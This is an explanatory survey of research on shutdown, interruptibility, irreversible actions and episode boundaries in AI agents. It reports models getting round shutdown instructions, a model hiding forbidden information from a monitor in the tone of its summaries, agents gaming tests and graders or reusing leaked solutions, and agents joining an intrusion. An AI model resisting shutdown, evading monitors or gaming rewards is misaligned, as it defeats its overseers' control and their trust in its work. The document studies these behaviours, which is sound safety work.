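The researchers used these estimates in two ways. One version penalizes transitions that look hard to reverse. It helped an agent learn Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box the wrong way can make a level unsolvable, and the agent came to solve all 1,000 levels in the test consistently. The other version rejects such actions and makes the agent choose again. In a small world where walking on grass spoils it, an agent with this filter learned to reach its goal without stepping on any, though more slowly than an ordinary agent. The filter had learned from the recorded behaviour of a random policy, so training the agent without damage depended on earlier experience in which damage could occur.

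The method can mistake a habit for an irreversible change. If an agent always visits the kitchen before the garden, the network may treat the move to the garden as irreversible. The designer also has to choose a threshold, which may let irreversible actions through if it is too lenient or stop the agent from learning its task if it is too strict. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises using a single threshold everywhere and a fixed time window for comparing observations. It replaces the network with a running estimate of whether the agent gets back within a set number of steps, and adds an explicit rollback. A rollback is useful in a simulator but can't repair permanent damage.

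Some irreversible actions are helpful. Grinsztajn and colleagues note that some permanently remove a risk, and an agent that avoids all irreversible actions may never finish a useful job.

### Asking someone who knows

An agent can avoid trying a fatal action if someone tells it what to do instead. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a network to recognise when a robot has entered an irreversible state and needs a person to intervene. If even a person can't undo the mistake, the agent has to ask for help before making it.

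*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor before it acts. The reward at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and the agent maximises the product of these chances over all steps. A 99.9% chance per step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The total risk therefore has to stay small, which a shrinking average risk per step does not guarantee.

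"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" assumes that advice for one situation works almost as well in a similar one. Even so, it proves that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, the paper's algorithm becomes almost as safe as the mentor in the long run while asking less and less often.

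The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result to agents that must also earn reward, in a world with endless new situations and no resets. The agent's total shortfall compared with the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, but the guarantee can be weak. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a situation, the bound grows roughly as

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

With ten numbers, the agent needs about four million ($2^{22}$) times as many steps to halve the guaranteed average shortfall. The mentor's mistakes also don't count against the agent, so the method is only as safe as the mentor.

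### Evidence from agents that use tools

*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested how language-model agents learn to handle rare, irreversible harm. Its SafeTask benchmark contains 1,295 harmless requests from 64 areas of business. In about 12% of episodes, carrying out the request directly is likely to cause a catastrophe because of a hidden hazard. The agent can check first, but each check slightly lowers its reward.

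| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, penalties × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 99.7% | 94.3% | 66.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 99.3% | 94.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 99.0% | 95.9% | 56.9% |

*Share of hazardous episodes in which the agent caused harm, from Dong and colleagues.*

GRPO made all three models more dangerous because acting directly, like the shortcut, earned more on average. Raising the penalty for harm should have corrected this, but GRPO divides each reward by the spread within its group. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the eighth causes a catastrophe, the harmful attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000. If nothing goes wrong, and six attempts act directly and earn 1 while two check first and earn 0.8, each careful attempt gets −1.73, so the 0.2 lost by checking counts about two-thirds as much as a catastrophe.

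TAP, the researchers' own method, gives much more weight to the worst attempts in each group. It reduced harm below the original level in all three models, but the models still caused harm in more than half of the hazardous episodes. They completed at least 94% of the hazard-free tasks.

This experiment varied how training treats failure, not whether the environment resets. Wan and colleagues did the same with robots, which accepted more falls when training counted rewards after a reset. That result fits the argument that agents take more risks when dying loses them less reward, but a fall led to a reset whether or not the later rewards counted.

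*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a population of agents that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In the model, a sandbox that rewards only the task favours agents that always choose it, and these agents fail as soon as the environment rewards conduct instead. The paper reports experiments on small neural networks but only proposes one on language models.

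None of these experiments isolates resets as a cause of later risk-taking. That would require training two copies of an agent on the same tasks and rewards, one in a sandbox that is restored after every task and the other in a sandbox where damage persists. Real-world incidents can't settle the question either. In the summer of 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their abilities. Brennan and colleagues point out that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour.

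## Does an agent learn to avoid being stopped?

When a human operator presses a stop button, the ending can count as part of the task or as outside it, just as at a step cap. If it counts as part of the task, an agent that maximises reward will adapt to it, and may do so by avoiding situations in which people press the button.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, because the outdoor job matters more. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we count each trip as one job, the average reward for going out falls from 1 to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The shutdowns have accidentally changed the task, since the owner still wants the boxes from outside.

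### Obeying a stop without learning from it

Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and to leave the environment as it was. During an interruption the agent follows a separate policy, $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, such as "stand still" or "step back from the cliff". The probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $t$ becomes

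$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(s)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's ordinary policy, $I(s)$ is 1 in states that call for an interruption and 0 elsewhere, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys. The designer controls $\theta_t$, which has to rise to 1 over time.

An agent is safely interruptible if these interruptions don't distort what it eventually learns. Let $h_t$ be everything that has happened up to step $t$, interruptions included. Let $V^{*}(h_t)$ be the value of the best policy from there on and $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ the value of the agent's own policy, both calculated as if no interruption would ever happen again. The strong form of the definition requires that

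$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl[V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr]=0$$

for any rule about when to interrupt and any interruption policy, given a suitable schedule for $\theta_t$. In a weaker form, only the average gap has to vanish. A safely interruptible warehouse robot keeps going outside for boxes, however often people have carried it back in.

An agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In state 1, action $b$ earns 0.9 and the agent stays there. Action $a$ earns 1 and leads to state 2, where $a$ also earns 1 but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0.

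- Without interruptions, always choosing $a$ is best, with a value of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$.
- If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the value of that policy from state 1 is below $1 + 0.5\times 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75$. The last 0.5 generously assumes a reward of 1 on every step after the second.
- Always choosing $b$ in state 1 is worth $0.9/(1-0.5) = 1.8$, because the agent never enters the state where interruptions happen.

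The agent therefore ends up with 0.9 per step. The difference between 2 and 1.8 never disappears, so this agent isn't safely interruptible even in the weaker sense.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning updates its estimate for an action using the estimated value of the best action in the next state, whether or not the agent takes that action. In the counterexample, its target for $a$ in state 1 converges to $1 + 0.5\times 2 = 2$ no matter how often an interruption follows, so the agent still prefers $a$.

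Sarsa is a close relative of Q-learning, named after the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action. Its update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

where $a'$ is the action the agent actually takes next. If an interruption forces $b$ in state 2, the poor value of $b$ enters the estimate for the earlier choice. Sarsa's estimate for $a$ ends up below 1.75, and it learns to choose $b$.

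A small change to Sarsa fixes this. When an interruption forces an action, the modified algorithm, Safe Sarsa, draws $a'$ from the agent's ordinary policy and uses that in the update. The agent still carries out the forced action, but its estimates converge to the same values as without interruptions.

Q-learning's success also depends on how the software records the stop. If the warehouse software recorded a shutdown as an ordinary result of trying to carry a box, with a reward of 0 and the robot back indoors, Q-learning would average the zeros into its estimate and keep the robot inside, as Sarsa would. The proof covers interruptions that change the agent's actions but not how the environment responds to those actions.

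### What the proof assumes

The results for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa require a finite number of states, bounded rewards and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. Like most such proofs, they also assume that every state stays reachable, so they don't cover the irreversible mistakes that are a common reason for having a stop button. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state. For example, if a person always stopped the robot at the door, it could never learn the value of the outdoor job.

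For this reason $\theta_t$ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One schedule that satisfies the proof is $\theta_t = 1 - c/\log t$, with $c$ between 0 and 1. With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes interruptions more reliable but leaves less room to explore. This is awkward for a safety device, but the schedule has to work even in the worst case, where an operator tries to interrupt at every step.

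Orseau and Armstrong also prove the weaker form for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being switched off. No real computer could run it, and it too has to ignore some interruptions while it learns.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every algorithm can easily be changed so that it doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. It lists policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, as the doubtful case. These methods include PPO and GRPO, the usual algorithms for training language models. Scheduled interruptions are another open problem. If a robot shuts down at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, but an agent that expects no further interruptions has no reason to do this.

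### When agents learn from each other's interruptions

An agent can also adapt to interruptions of another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare brake when Bob's car is close. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, because the faster trip outweighs the small penalty. If Adam later needs to slow down for snow, he can't do it safely.

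Agents in a group may never settle on a best policy, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace the requirement of optimality with two others. The agents must keep exploring, and, given the current estimates, the state and the actions, each update must not depend on how likely interruptions are.

Q-learning meets this condition if every agent sees the others' actions and learns a value for each combination of actions, but not if each agent sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if they match. The second agent currently prefers 1 and picks 0 only when exploring, 10% of the time. The first agent is then rewarded on a tenth of the steps when it chooses 0. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1 on 90% of steps, that fraction falls to a hundredth, and the first agent's estimate of the value of 0 also falls.

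The remedy is to tell all agents when any of them has been interrupted and to drop those steps from the data. In the example, the success rate on the remaining steps is 10% again. Dropping data is safe here because the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the actions, not on what happens afterwards. If the developer instead dropped every step that led to a certain state, the agents would learn that the state was unreachable. Orseau and Armstrong warn of such biases. Overlong filtering carries a similar risk because it discards answers based on how they turned out.

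These proofs are for agents that store their values in a table. El Mhamdi and colleagues think a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agents into, and suggest replaying more experience from long uninterrupted stretches.

### An emergency stop marked as a termination

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, someone else briefly controls the agent during an interruption, and the interaction continues. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that designers can also model an intervention as the end of a run, followed by a new one. In that case, the learner needs a value for the moment of the stop.

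In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa show how much this value matters. They used a simulated supervisor with an emergency stop to fine-tune policies that had learned from demonstrations. Their method subtracts 1 from the reward for each stop and rewards the agent for staying close to its original policy. In one test, on a simulated lunar lander, they removed the penalty but marked each stop as a termination. The policy still learned to avoid stops, and its success at landing collapsed, even though it should have stayed as it was without the penalty.

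Let $e$ be 1 if the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside the terms for staying close to the original policy, the target for a step that ends in a stop is

$$y = \begin{cases} -e & \text{if the stop is a termination}\\ -e + \gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{if the stop is a truncation}\end{cases}$$

Suppose those other terms are worth 0.1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, so carrying on is worth about 10. If a stop is treated as a termination, the agent loses that 10 in addition to receiving the explicit penalty of 1. Even with no penalty, it would lose 10 at every stop, which can be enough to make a large departure from its original policy worthwhile. If the terms were worth −0.1 per step, treating stops as terminations would make them attractive.

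Pronovost and colleagues therefore bootstrap through the stop, as Pardo and colleagues did through a step cap. The penalty for a stop is then the 1 that the designer chose. Unlike Orseau and Armstrong, they want the agent to learn from stops, because their supervisor intervenes when the agent does something wrong. The shutdowns in the rain, by contrast, carried no information about whether the robot should fetch boxes.

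Even with the right target, an agent can avoid being stopped without doing the task. One simulated supervisor stopped the lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which trains only on stops, produced a lander that stayed away from the ground. The new method produced one that landed successfully, because it kept the policy close to the original, which had already learned something about landing.

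How much an agent can learn from being stopped depends on when the supervisor steps in. If every action except the best one triggers a stop, only the best policy avoids all stops, but if only one action in one state triggers a stop, an enormous number of policies avoid it, and most of them are useless. Late stops are also less informative. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the earlier method's success rate fell from 62% to 1%, while the new method's stayed at 99%.

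The new method's advantage comes from the original policy. When the researchers started from a policy trained only on stops, which succeeded almost half the time, fine-tuning barely changed its success rate. They did not test human supervisors. The landers could avoid a stop only by flying differently, but an agent that could disable the stop button would have another way to reduce its penalties.

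### Agents that gain from a shutdown

A penalty on every step can instead give an agent an incentive to be stopped. Martin and colleagues' result about negative rewards implies that an agent penalized on every step will press its own stop button as soon as it can, even if nobody has programmed it to want to die or given it a concept of death.

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire. The agent would shut itself down once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself enough to become dangerous. Other tripwires need an explicit condition that the agent must not violate, and a capable agent might find a way round it. But they acknowledge that an agent with negative rewards is a hazard and would need a safe way to shut itself down. If it couldn't reach the shutdown button, it might also misbehave until somebody pressed it.

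Elliott Thornley proved that an agent whose preferences meet six conditions will try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen without one, and try to cause a shutdown if it prefers what would happen with one. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the theorem in detail. Adjusting the rewards so that the agent values both outcomes equally is fragile, because one more coin on either side breaks the tie.

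### Training for neutrality about length

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose agents that have preferences only between episodes of the same length. Such an agent prefers three coins in ten steps to two coins in ten steps, but has no preference between either of them and any episode of twenty steps. This differs from valuing the episodes equally, because adding a coin to the longer one still doesn't make the agent prefer it. The agent also has a reason not to give up a coin to change the episode's length, for example by delaying a shutdown, because it would end up with one coin fewer at whichever length results.

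To train this behaviour, they lower the reward when an agent keeps choosing episodes of the same length. The agent does best by varying the length at random and collecting as much as it can within each one. Two scores measure the result:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} \Pr(l)\log_2 \Pr(l)$$

$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_{l} \Pr(l)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[C\mid l]}{\mathbb{E}^{*}[C\mid l]}$$

Here $\Pr(l)$ is the probability that the agent's episode has length $l$, $C$ is the number of coins it collects, and the star marks the best possible policy for that length. With two possible lengths, an even split has a neutrality of 1, and a 90–10 split has 0.47.

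The first experiments used simple agents in small gridworlds, where a button delays the end of the episode. The agents learned to score well on both measures. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the training to neural-network agents and to two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neural-network agents scored higher on usefulness than conventionally trained agents using the same algorithm, by 11% with PPO and by 18% with A2C, a related algorithm.

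They then gave the language models an unfamiliar choice, in which they could pay to influence when a shutdown happened.

| Model | Average chance of interfering, before | After | Interfering is the likeliest choice, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% | 30% | 59% of prompts | 1% |
| Llama | 42% | 23% | 53% of prompts | 0% |

*Effect of the training on paying to influence a shutdown, from Cullen and colleagues.*

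The near-complete success in the last two columns applies to a model that always gives its most likely answer. Language models usually choose an answer at random, in proportion to each answer's probability. Used that way, the trained Qwen would still give something up to influence the shutdown almost a third of the time.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents can perform much worse than ordinary ones. Suppose the agent can collect one coin in a short episode and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always presses the button that extends the episode and collects 100. A neutral agent splits its episodes evenly between short and long and averages 50.5. Both get a perfect usefulness score, because the score compares each episode only with others of the same length. Adding coins to the long episode can make the loss arbitrarily large. Thorstad compares the reasoning to that of a tax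 dodger who argues that, whether or not he goes to jail, he is better off having kept the money. The tax dodger ignores how not paying affects his chance of going to jail, just as the neutral agent ignores how the button affects the length of its episode.

Thorstad adds that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They accept the loss of ordinary usefulness deliberately, because an agent that extends its episodes whenever this brings more coins has the incentive that the training should remove. Whether the training is worth that loss depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without it.

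Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem does not account for humans asking the agent to stop. The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. An agent that respects human wishes would violate this assumption once somebody asked it to stop. The request can also change what the agent expects from continuing, because it is evidence that continuing may do harm. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The objection holds only if training has produced an agent that cares about such requests.

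### Models that can read about their own shutdown

The learners in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs know about stops only from the rewards that follow them, and a permanent shutdown gives them no later rewards to learn from. However, Martin and colleagues show that the idealised agent AIXI may keep believing that a cliff is fatal even though it has never jumped off it. A language model can get a similar belief from text. Even if nobody ever interrupted it in training, it can read in its instructions that a shutdown is coming and work out how that would affect its task.

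Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues on 13 models, including several leading ones from 2025. The models solved a series of mathematics problems, calling a program to get each new one. Partway through, they were told that the next call would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown and answered further problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When they were instructed to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

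Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the strengthened instructions also explained how to comply, by continuing to call for the next problem. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were being shut down so a more capable system could replace them. If the models had a strong drive for self-preservation, that explanation should have increased their resistance. Thorstad concludes that the experiment is not strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear, and points out that continuing did no significant harm in this task.

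These models changed their behaviour within a single conversation, without further training, whereas Sarsa would have kept avoiding interruptions until somebody changed its update rule. Correct targets at a stop keep training from adding an accidental incentive to avoid it, but they don't determine what a model will do when its instructions to finish a task conflict with an order to stop.

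## Does the end of the episode limit what an agent cares about?

In ordinary episodic training, rewards after a reset don't count towards the return of actions taken before it, so training seems to give an agent no reason to influence later episodes. A coding agent, for example, would gain nothing by hiding a useful file for its next attempt or weakening a grader used in later episodes. Whether this is true depends on the learning algorithm, how developers select among trained agents, and what the reset actually erases.

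### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is the unit that a designer picks because it seems natural, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training actively punishes a model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens after July can affect an update. It may be much shorter, but a designer can't shorten it just by calling a smaller unit an episode. For instance, even if a designer treats each token a language model predicts as an episode, the usual training can still reward thinking ahead, because it also favours computations that help to predict later tokens.

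Even when the two kinds of episode coincide, a model's goals can extend beyond the episode. Suppose training rewards a model for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The goals "collect coins for ten minutes" and "collect coins forever" may lead to the same behaviour during training, and so earn the same reward. Training could instil the longer-term goal because it is simpler. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a real agent whose training was similarly ambiguous. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

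A model with a longer-term goal might even get more reward. If a company rewards a model each day for decisions that look good for long-term profit, the highest-scoring model may be one that actually aims at long-term profit.

A comment under Carlsmith's post argues that the concept of an incentivized episode is confused. Suppose developers could read a model's goals from its internal activity, and rewarded it for caring about events after a certain date. If all the rewards arrived before that date, then by Carlsmith's definition training would put no direct pressure on the model to care about later events, even though the developers designed the training to make it care about them. The commenter suggests the name "incentivizing episode", because we know which events cause the updates but not which goals the updates promote.

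Carlsmith partly anticipates this objection. He limits the definition to consequences that have already occurred, and notes that a supervisor's predictions could train long-term goals even with short episodes. The objection is correct that we can't determine from a definition which goals a model will learn. But experiments can answer the narrower question of whether training reinforces an agent's choice to give up reward now for the benefit of a later episode.

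### A prisoner's dilemma against one's later self

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduces a minimal test in which an agent either cooperates or defects at each step. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 on the current step and raises it by 1 on the next.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting | Reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
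| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

*Rewards in the test by Krueger and colleagues.*

An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The agent can't observe its previous action, and the discount factor is 0, so each step is effectively its own episode. If the boundary works as intended, the agent should learn to defect.

A simple policy-gradient method did learn to defect. Whatever the agent did on the previous step, defecting now earns 0.5 more than cooperating. One might still expect past cooperation to get some credit, because it leads to better starts and therefore higher rewards. But a good start adds the same bonus $k$ to both actions, and such a bonus cancels out of the average update:

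$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,\bigl[R(s,a)+k\bigr]\,\nabla\log\pi(a) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,R(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a)$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$, $R(s,a)$ is its reward, and $\nabla\log\pi(a)$ is the direction of change that makes $a$ more likely. The extra term is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, so making one action more likely makes the other less likely. This also settles a doubt that Carlsmith raises in a footnote, at least for this simple algorithm. An unexpectedly good start makes individual updates larger, but on average it doesn't favour cooperation.

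### How averaging can reward cooperation

Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate. With a discount factor of 0, its estimate for each action is the average reward that action has earned so far. The agent picks the action with the higher estimate on 90% of steps and chooses at random between the two on the rest, so it takes the action with the higher estimate about 95% of the time.

Suppose it prefers cooperation for 100 steps and then defection for another 100. Ignoring the moment of the switch, the expected averages are:

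| Period | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers cooperation | −0.05 (95 steps) | 0.45 (5 steps) |
| Prefers defection | −0.95 (5 steps) | −0.45 (95 steps) |
| Both together | −0.095 | −0.405 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 within each period, yet cooperating looks better overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because most cooperative steps followed other cooperative steps, and most defections followed other defections.

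The same effect can sustain cooperation. While the agent mostly cooperates, its occasional random defections usually earn 0.5 and gradually raise the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent defects several times in a row. Each defection after the first earns −0.5, which lowers the average for defecting until the agent returns to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, Krueger and colleagues' agent cooperated most of the time, and its value estimates for cooperating and defecting were both close to −0.07. In the other runs it settled on defection, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. Cooperation persisted when they extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. However, it appeared only when the agent started with one invented memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and its first step was treated as following cooperation.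 Without this initialisation, the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that a discount factor of 0 does not guarantee defection, but it gives no reason to think that Q-learning usually learns to cooperate across episode boundaries.

### Selection from outside the episode

Developers often add an outer loop that compares whole learners and keeps the best. In population-based training, many learners train in parallel. At regular intervals, copies of the best 20% replace the worst 20%, and the program randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The learners in these experiments still updated only on immediate rewards, but with large populations and short intervals they often learned to cooperate.

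For example, suppose all five learners in a population cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defection and earns 0.5. The program then replaces another learner with a copy of the defector. The copy also earns 0.5 once, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. After that, both defectors earn −0.5 per step while the cooperators still earn 0, so the program gradually replaces the defectors with cooperators.

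Krueger and colleagues also tried an outer loop that maximised the total reward over one or more steps. It favoured cooperation too, but only when the total covered more than one step. Population-based training could favour cooperation even when it selected learners after every step, because a learner that cooperates now has probably also cooperated on the step before.

Carlsmith points out that researchers create another outer loop when they try several training methods and keep the most successful one, though he expects this loop to have much less influence than the updates themselves.

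### Moving the learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, places the learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each one to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then gives up reward, while the next learner to arrive gets the benefit. If there are more copies than steps between selections, no learner returns to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

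In the prisoner's dilemma, swapping reduced cooperation almost to the level without an outer loop. The exception was population-based training with only ten learners and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation in any run.

This limit failed in a simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender tried to predict which article a user would click. Showing an article increased that type of user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. A recommender could therefore improve its accuracy by making its audience more predictable. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster.

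Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce these changes, and without population-based training it mainly made learning harder. The researchers think the method is unsuitable here because the audiences become different over time, so the best recommendation in one copy of the environment may be wrong in the next. Swapping depends on interchangeable environments, which are easy to arrange in a small game but not with real users.

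### An agent in a sealed room

Some proposed safety designs depend on the episode boundary. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealised agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and all its remaining steps get a reward of 0.

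The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then its rewards are fixed, so gaining power outside would earn it no reward. It can still gain from influence inside the room, such as by persuading the operator to stay, because it loses reward if the operator leaves early. It also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

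Cohen and colleagues found a gap in this argument. The agent has to learn what its reward is and might conclude that it is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the one the operator typed. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both theories fit the evidence equally well. An agent that believes its reward is the stored number could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changes that number.

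To discourage such theories, the design penalises models of the world that need a lot of memory during an episode. A model's initial weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}$$

where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells it needs and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, a model that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. A harmless model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends, so it should need less memory than one that tracks how the agent's actions change the outside world and, through it, the reward.

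Cohen and colleagues prove that, as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that accurate but harmful models always need more memory than the true one, and that nobody has tampered with the computer. Their empirical evidence for the first assumption is weak. They found that memory use increased with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. No real computer could run the agent, because it has to consider models of the entire world.

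### Limiting optimisation to one step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method that can be used with real language models. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training adjusts each action to increase all the rewards that follow it. MONA instead chooses each action to maximise

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer approves of in advance. Training doesn't reward it for an early step that secretly sets up a later trick.

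The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

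In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Ordinary training taught the model to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh applicant whose loan should be approved, it presented the finances favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it made the same finances sound doubtful. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without this information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

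The third task was a small gridworld in which the episode was supposed to end when a camera saw a block fall into a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera to keep the episode going, then scored with both blocks. An agent with a planning horizon of one step pushed a single block into the hole, as intended. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed to plan a few steps ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

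The approval must not depend on what actually happens later. In one version of the loan task, the researchers judged each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision. The trick returned because the agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can reduce performance. An agent trained this way would struggle to discover a strategy like AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand. In theory, though, the trained policy does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action correctly reflects the action's value assuming that the expert takes over afterwards. In January 2025, the researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of the time.

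MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. MONA doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid longer tricks either, since the model could find one by chance or have learned goals that lead to them before this training began.

### What survives a reset

For language-model agents, a reset often leaves something behind. Several training projects in 2026 found that their agents had earned rewards by recovering solutions from the environment:

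- In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents retrieved official fixes from a project's version history and copied working code from leftover build files.
- *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains one source of such files. Developers build a project with the correct solution to check that the task works, and traces of the solution remain. The project now deletes all version history after the task's starting point.
- An audit in *Avalon-M1* (2026) found the solution still on the main branch in 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from one collection. It also found a test program that read its result from a file the agent could create.

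Most of these leaks came from how developers had prepared the tasks, but leaks from earlier episodes are also possible. *Ouroboros* (2026), a coding agent that modifies its own code, had access to its operator's home directory in some older test runs, so a repeated attempt could leave files on the operator's real desktop.

A leak of this kind doesn't by itself extend the incentivized episode. Suppose an agent leaves a hint in a folder that survives the reset. Later attempts that look in the folder do better, so training reinforces looking. Training doesn't reinforce leaving the hint, because the attempt that left it got no extra reward. An outer loop could reinforce leaving hints, because a population that leaves itself hints would score higher in the long run. Froger and colleagues' sequential training deliberately rewards an agent for its success on later tasks.

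Developers can let an agent keep notes during an episode without letting them pass into the next one. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), files remain when the software clears the agent's conversation to make room, but every episode starts with a fresh workspace. *One to More, More to One* (2026) similarly separates grading from the agent's work by copying only the agent's source code changes into a new sandbox before running the hidden tests, so altered tools and background processes can't affect the score.

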